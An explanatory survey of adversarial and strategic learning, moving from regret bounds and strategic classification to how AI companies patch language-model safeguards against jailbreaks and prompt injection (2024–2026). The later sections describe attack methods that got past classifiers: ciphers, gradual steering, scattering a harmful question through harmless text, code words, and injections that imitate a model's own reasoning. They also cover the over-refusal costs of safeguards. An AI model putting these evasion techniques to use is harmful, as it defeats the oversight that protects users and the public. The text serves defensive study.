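Finding a single solution with the same guarantee is NP-hard in general. But cross-entropy is convex in the probabilities that a network outputs, so averaging the networks' outputs gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. In tests on handwritten digits with four corruptions at a time, the method did far better than training every network on the same corruption or switching to the next corruption with each new network. It also beat training on an equal mix of all four. After 50 rounds, the worst-case loss was between 1.25 and 1.31 for a network drawn at random, and between 0.19 and 0.34 for the averaged outputs. Averaging thus raised the geometric mean probability given to the correct digit from under 30 percent to over 70 percent.

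The defender has to train a new network in every round, which *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (2018) describes as too much computation for real applications. Greater precision also requires much more computation. In a similar method that Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues used for general optimization problems in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014), halving the error requires four times as many calls to the oracle.

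### When people respond to the filter in use

Multiplicative weights judges every filter by the messages that actually arrived. But a spammer who sees the filter before writing would have sent a different message to a different filter. Let $r_t(f)$ be what the person in round $t$ submits when facing classifier $f$, and let $f_t$ be the classifier in use. Ordinary regret, also called *external regret*, and *Stackelberg regret* are

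$$R_{\text{ext}}=\sum_t\ell(f_t,r_t(f_t))-\min_f\sum_t\ell(f,r_t(f_t)),$$

$$R_{\text{Stack}}=\sum_t\ell(f_t,r_t(f_t))-\min_f\sum_t\ell(f,r_t(f)).$$

External regret compares the defender with the best classifier on the same submissions. Stackelberg regret lets people respond to the alternative classifier too.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, constructed a case where a defender cannot keep both kinds of regret low. The defender has two linear filters, and senders can alter their messages slightly. The table shows the average error.

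| | Messages written for filter A | Messages written for filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Filter B | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A defender who always uses A has an error of 0.20, which is lower than B's error once senders respond. But B would have had an error of only 0.05 on the same messages, so the external regret grows by 0.15 per round. A defender who minimizes external regret switches to B. The senders then write for B, and the error rises to 0.25. Minimizing external regret now gives the defender no reason to switch back, because A would be wrong on 90 percent of the new messages. Most of those errors would be on honest senders who have to adjust their messages to pass A but not to pass B.

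Conitzer's inspection game has the same structure. Skipping the inspection is better for the defender against any fixed behavior by the other player, so a defender with low external regret learns to stop inspecting and loses the benefit of commitment. In a zero-sum game with hidden draws, the defender needs only low external regret, because it keeps the average loss close to the game's value and no commitment can guarantee a lower loss.

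### Learning from one response at a time

To keep Stackelberg regret low, the defender has to estimate how people would have responded to classifiers it didn't use. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, studied a defender who sees only the altered messages and their true labels, and doesn't know the originals or the spammers' costs. Only spammers alter their messages. Each spammer wants a high score $\beta^\top x$, where $\beta$ contains the filter's weights, and pays for the change. If the cost is half the squared distance, the spammer moves the features along the weights, as in Brückner and Scheffer's model, and raises the score to

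$$\beta^\top x+\|\beta\|^2.$$

This score is convex in $\beta$, and so is the logistic loss on the spam, which increases with the score. The defender can therefore use gradient descent without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The result extends to other convex costs if doubling a change always multiplies its cost by the same factor, and that factor is greater than 2. The result also assumes that honest senders don't adapt. If they did, the extra term in their score would lower their loss and could destroy the convexity.

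The defender still can't calculate the slope for spam without knowing how the spammer would answer a slightly different filter. It therefore shifts the weights slightly in a random direction before each round and estimates the slope from the resulting loss. If spammers make up a constant share of senders, the total regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ if nobody adapts. Halving the average regret then takes 16 times as many rounds, rather than 4 times as many.

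Chen, Liu and Podimata extract more information from each response. If people can move their features by at most $\delta$, a person's response to any other classifier must lie within $2\delta$ of the observed response. The defender therefore knows the loss of every linear classifier whose boundary is more than $2\delta$ from the observed response. Their algorithm repeatedly divides the set of classifiers according to what each response reveals. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* points out that, in unfavorable cases, the algorithm's regret bound can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

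The algorithm in that 2026 paper has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same rate as multiplicative weights, if the defender knows which changes each applicant could make. Applicants alter their features only if this gets them accepted, so a rejected applicant must have submitted their true features, and the defender can use these to work out how every other rule would have done. The defender also accepts everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds, so applicants in those rounds have no reason to change anything. With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, these make up about 2 percent of rounds. An earlier method learned only from such rounds, and its regret grew roughly as $T^{3/4}$.

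### Attackers who plan ahead

In the settings discussed so far, each person responds only to the current classifier. An attacker who stays for many rounds may accept a loss now to mislead the defender, for instance by attacking a minor target until the defender moves its guards there. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the defender wait before using what it learns.

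Suppose the attacker values a gain in the next round at $\gamma$ times the same gain now, perhaps because that is the chance of still being in business. If the defender waits $D$ rounds before reacting to an attack, misleading it can bring the attacker at most

$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma},$$

when no single round is worth more than 1. The attacker then never gives up more than this amount in the current round. With $\gamma=0.9$, Haghtalab and colleagues' formula prescribes a delay of 70 rounds to keep the amount below 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$, the delay is 922 rounds.

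The defender also needs a learning method that tolerates approximate best responses. For strategic classification, the regret again grows as $T^{3/4}$, and an attacker who looks ten times as far ahead raises the bound by a factor of about 1.8. The defender has to know $\gamma$ in this setting. Zrnic and colleagues found that the slower player becomes the leader, and here the defender slows down deliberately to keep that position. However, a new attack keeps working during the delay.

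Attackers may also be learning, in which case they don't respond optimally right away. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment can depend on how the opponent learns. In one game with $M$ actions, the number is polynomial in $M$ against any opponent with low *swap regret*, meaning that the opponent could not have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another. The number is exponential against some opponents with only low external regret. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a good enough simulator of the opponent can make it polynomial again.

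These results assume that the opponent has the same actions in every round, but each loan applicant starts from a different record. Shao and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to applying the results to strategic classification. They also show that if applicants learn from the average of past rules and sometimes choose a slightly worse option, the defender may keep making mistakes forever, even if some rule would classify everyone correctly.

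### What the guarantees require

Multiplicative weights needs the loss of every filter in every round, including the filters not in use. An email provider can rerun its other filters on stored messages, but this gives the correct losses only if spammers would have sent the same messages against those filters. The 2026 method for applicants removes this requirement, but it needs a complete map of the possible changes.

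The bounds also compare the defender only with a fixed list of strategies. If spammers invent a trick that defeats all 100 filters, the defender's regret stays low while all the spam gets through. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) uses a more demanding benchmark, the best strategy for each round's opponent. The defender sees some context before each round, and an unknown rule from a known family links the context to the type of opponent. The total regret never exceeds a number that measures the complexity of the family, however long the game lasts. But the defender has to know the family in advance, so a completely new type of attacker is still a problem.

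Finally, all these methods assume that the defender eventually learns the true label of every input. But a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If staff review only the requests that a safeguard flags, they never learn which harmful ones it missed, so even a safeguard that missed every attack would have no recorded misses. Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, because one has to bite an apple to find out whether it is bad. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies when a learner with such feedback can keep the number of mistakes growing more slowly than the number of items. The learner chooses which item to examine next, which a defender can do with a backlog of stored files but not with attacks as they arrive.

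## 2024–2026: Patching language-model safeguards as attacks appear

A company that runs a chatbot releases a model with safeguards, people look for prompts that get past them, and the company patches the weaknesses it hears about. Regret guarantees don't cover this situation, because the company has no fixed list of filters and never learns about some of the attacks.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a method of writing prompts, that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defenses against such attacks, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the attack success rates originally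 reported for most of these defenses were near zero. A reported rate near zero may therefore mean only that a defense stops attacks that already existed when it was developed.

### Who leads at each step

| Step | What the player knows | Who can reply |
|---|---|---|
| The defender releases a safeguard | Earlier attacks | Attackers, who can test the finished safeguard |
| Attackers probe it | The answers they get, and often the general design | The defender, if it notices |
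| The defender patches the safeguard | The attacks it noticed | Attackers, who can test the patch |

The defender moves first by releasing a model, and attackers respond. A patch lets the defender respond to the attacks it has seen, but it is also a new commitment, so the defender moves first again in the next round.

An attack keeps working until the defender patches the weakness it exploits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but may need weeks or months to fix a fundamental weakness, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic is mainly concerned about people without expertise who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A patch after ten days would interrupt such a project, but would come too late to stop someone who needed only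 one answer.

The defender also has to find the attacks. Anthropic runs slower and more powerful classifiers on past conversations, pays vendors to watch forums and black markets, and offers up to $26,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on most questions in a dangerous field. A skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find one would earn at most $520 an hour. Payment matters because malicious attackers have a reason to save a good jailbreak for something important, since using it risks revealing it.

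The third cost falls on ordinary users, since a patch that blocks more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests.

### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a single observed jailbreak. Their best method puts a filter, itself a language model, in front of the chatbot and updates it in three steps:

1. Another language model summarizes the strategy behind the observed jailbreak, then writes prompts in the same style that ask for other harmful things. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
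2. The defender trains the filter on these prompts and on harmless ones from real conversations.
3. The defender resets the filter's threshold to keep the rate of refusals about where it was.

The researchers tried six strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. They prepared a variant of each that the filter had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simple letter-shifting cipher. Once the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6 percent for the original forms and by 93.6 percent for the unseen variants, averaged over three chatbots. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

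Most of the protection against variants depended on the extra prompts. When the defender trained only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, about 12 percent of all test attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent when it used the full set. Another method, in which a language model writes text-matching rules, also worked well against the original forms but lost much more of its effectiveness against the variants.

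These variants were the researchers' guesses at what attackers would do next. The researchers did not search for prompts that defeat the updated filter, as attackers do after a patch. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may be able to exploit its peculiarities. They also assume that the defender can recognize harmful answers after sending them. They expect rapid response to work best when no single failure does much damage.

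### Classifiers around a deployed model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system of two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. A language model writes the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. To respond to a new threat, the defender edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

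Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. An improved version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and it required 23.7 percent more computation. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested only the prototype.

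A public challenge with another early version of the classifiers did produce universal jailbreaks. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model answer in code words, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such attacks can make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score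 from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent.

The remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It took 50 percent more computation than the old pair, so Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of values that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

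The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that extracted at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
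| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear, but the evidence on robustness comes from a few discoveries. At the first system's rate of discovery, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the last system's better record could be luck. The prizes and questions also changed between tests. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

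A first stage that uses little compute can also become the weakest point. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes an initial design that protected the model only from prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks. Anthropic set the first stage of its original two-stage system to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, but this doesn't guarantee that it will escalate unknown ones.

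### Scoring whole sessions

Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the risk classifier and applied two protections to every request: an instruction telling the model to treat the user's message as data, and a step in which the model rereads its own answer for harm. On one small open model, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 9.7 percent of the time, while an attacker allowed ten attempts at each request succeeded on 45 percent of requests. Most of the increase came from repetition, because an attacker who never saw the replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests. Across the two models tested, the defense also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points.

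Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, therefore score a defense over whole sessions and include its effect on ordinary users. The defender maximizes

$$V=(1-\lambda)\,Q+\lambda\,R,$$

where $Q$ is the share of attackers' sessions in which no attack succeeds, $R$ is the share of ordinary users' sessions that the defense doesn't block, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to ordinary users.

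Suppose a safeguard independently blocks each of an attacker's prompts with probability 0.9, and the attacker will try 20 times. All 20 attempts fail with probability $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. If the defender instead ends the session at the third blocked prompt, the attacker fails with probability $0.9^3\approx0.73$.

An ordinary user who also sends 20 prompts, each wrongly blocked with probability 0.01, reaches three blocks in about one session in 1,000. But a chemist whose prompts trigger the safeguard 10 percent of the time loses 32 percent of sessions. If all users were like the chemist, the limit would raise $Q$ by 0.61 and lower $R$ by 0.32, so it would be worthwhile only for $\lambda$ below about 0.65. The limit also works only if attackers cannot easily start again. With ten accounts, the attacker in this example succeeds 96 percent of the time.

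Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. They calculated that ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that got past all the individual defenses. But the players weren't subject to this rule and might have been more careful if they had been. The researchers also had to build the ordinary users' sessions by joining unrelated prompts.

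Counting blocked sessions misses some of the harm to users. Adding defensive instructions to the chatbot's own prompt made its answers to harmless questions shorter and changed their content, even when it refused no questions.

### A patch in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken them shortly after the launch, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

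Amazon researchers then reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99 percent figure is for a technique Anthropic had already seen, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that unseen variants would get through more often.

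Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it attributes the limited damage to a *safety margin*. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly lets through only those requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which caused more false alarms. In August it revised the model's biology safeguards to reduce them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the revised system handed biology questions to a less capable model about 85 percent less often.

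Adversarial risk counts every error equally, so by that measure the Amazon technique would be as bad as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them.

### Training attackers and defenders together

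A defender can also play many rounds before release by training an attacking model alongside the defending one, which researchers call *self-play*. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that self-play improved safety by 17.33 percent more than training the defender against a fixed attacker.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, applied the idea at OpenAI on the scale of the company's largest training runs of this type, mainly against prompt injection. Each round works as follows:

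1. The system picks a task for the defending model, such as searching the web, and one piece of material that the attacker may edit, such as a single search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing a password.
2. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it until satisfied.
3. Automatic checks reject injections that a real attacker could not have placed there.
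4. The attacker earns a reward if the final injection achieves the goal. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

The last condition makes the game general-sum and prevents the defender from doing well by refusing all work. In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods when it trained against one defender, but training against several led it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

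One method that emerged late in training imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistook the attacker's plan for its own. In a test with conflicting instructions, GPT-5.1, which had not trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 5.2 percent of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had, resisted 95.9 percent. In scenarios from a public hacking competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4 percent of attempts. On types of tasks and attacks that the researchers had kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 percent of attacks.

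The order of training favors the defender in these comparisons. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attempts, but it had not trained against that model. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. But the competition test also left out the additional protections around a deployed model. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations.

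### Does patching converge?

In the self-play trials, later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, and the defender's resistance to new attacks rose fairly steadily. The players therefore did not just cycle through the same strategies, as Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier did when it retrained on each attack. But the trials used a fixed set of tasks, while deployed models keep gaining new tools and abilities that attackers can exploit.

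If patches eliminate a fifth of the remaining kinds of jailbreak each month and new features introduce two new kinds, the number settles at ten, because patches then remove as many as the features add. It would approach zero only if new kinds stopped appearing. Nobody knows either rate for any real system, and the number of vulnerabilities that testers find also depends on their skill and the size of the prizes.

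The companies' expectations go beyond this evidence. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel" in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which helps make the next model more robust. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to find the major jailbreaks before malicious users do.

Patching can protect people even if it never converges, as long as finding new attacks takes enough work. Suppose each universal jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and stops working after ten days. Someone who needs the model's help for 90 days has to find nine in a row, which takes 450 hours. If the defender fails to notice the first one, 50 hours are enough. Attackers can also share what they find, and automated attackers such as GPT-Red could greatly reduce the human effort needed for each new jailbreak.
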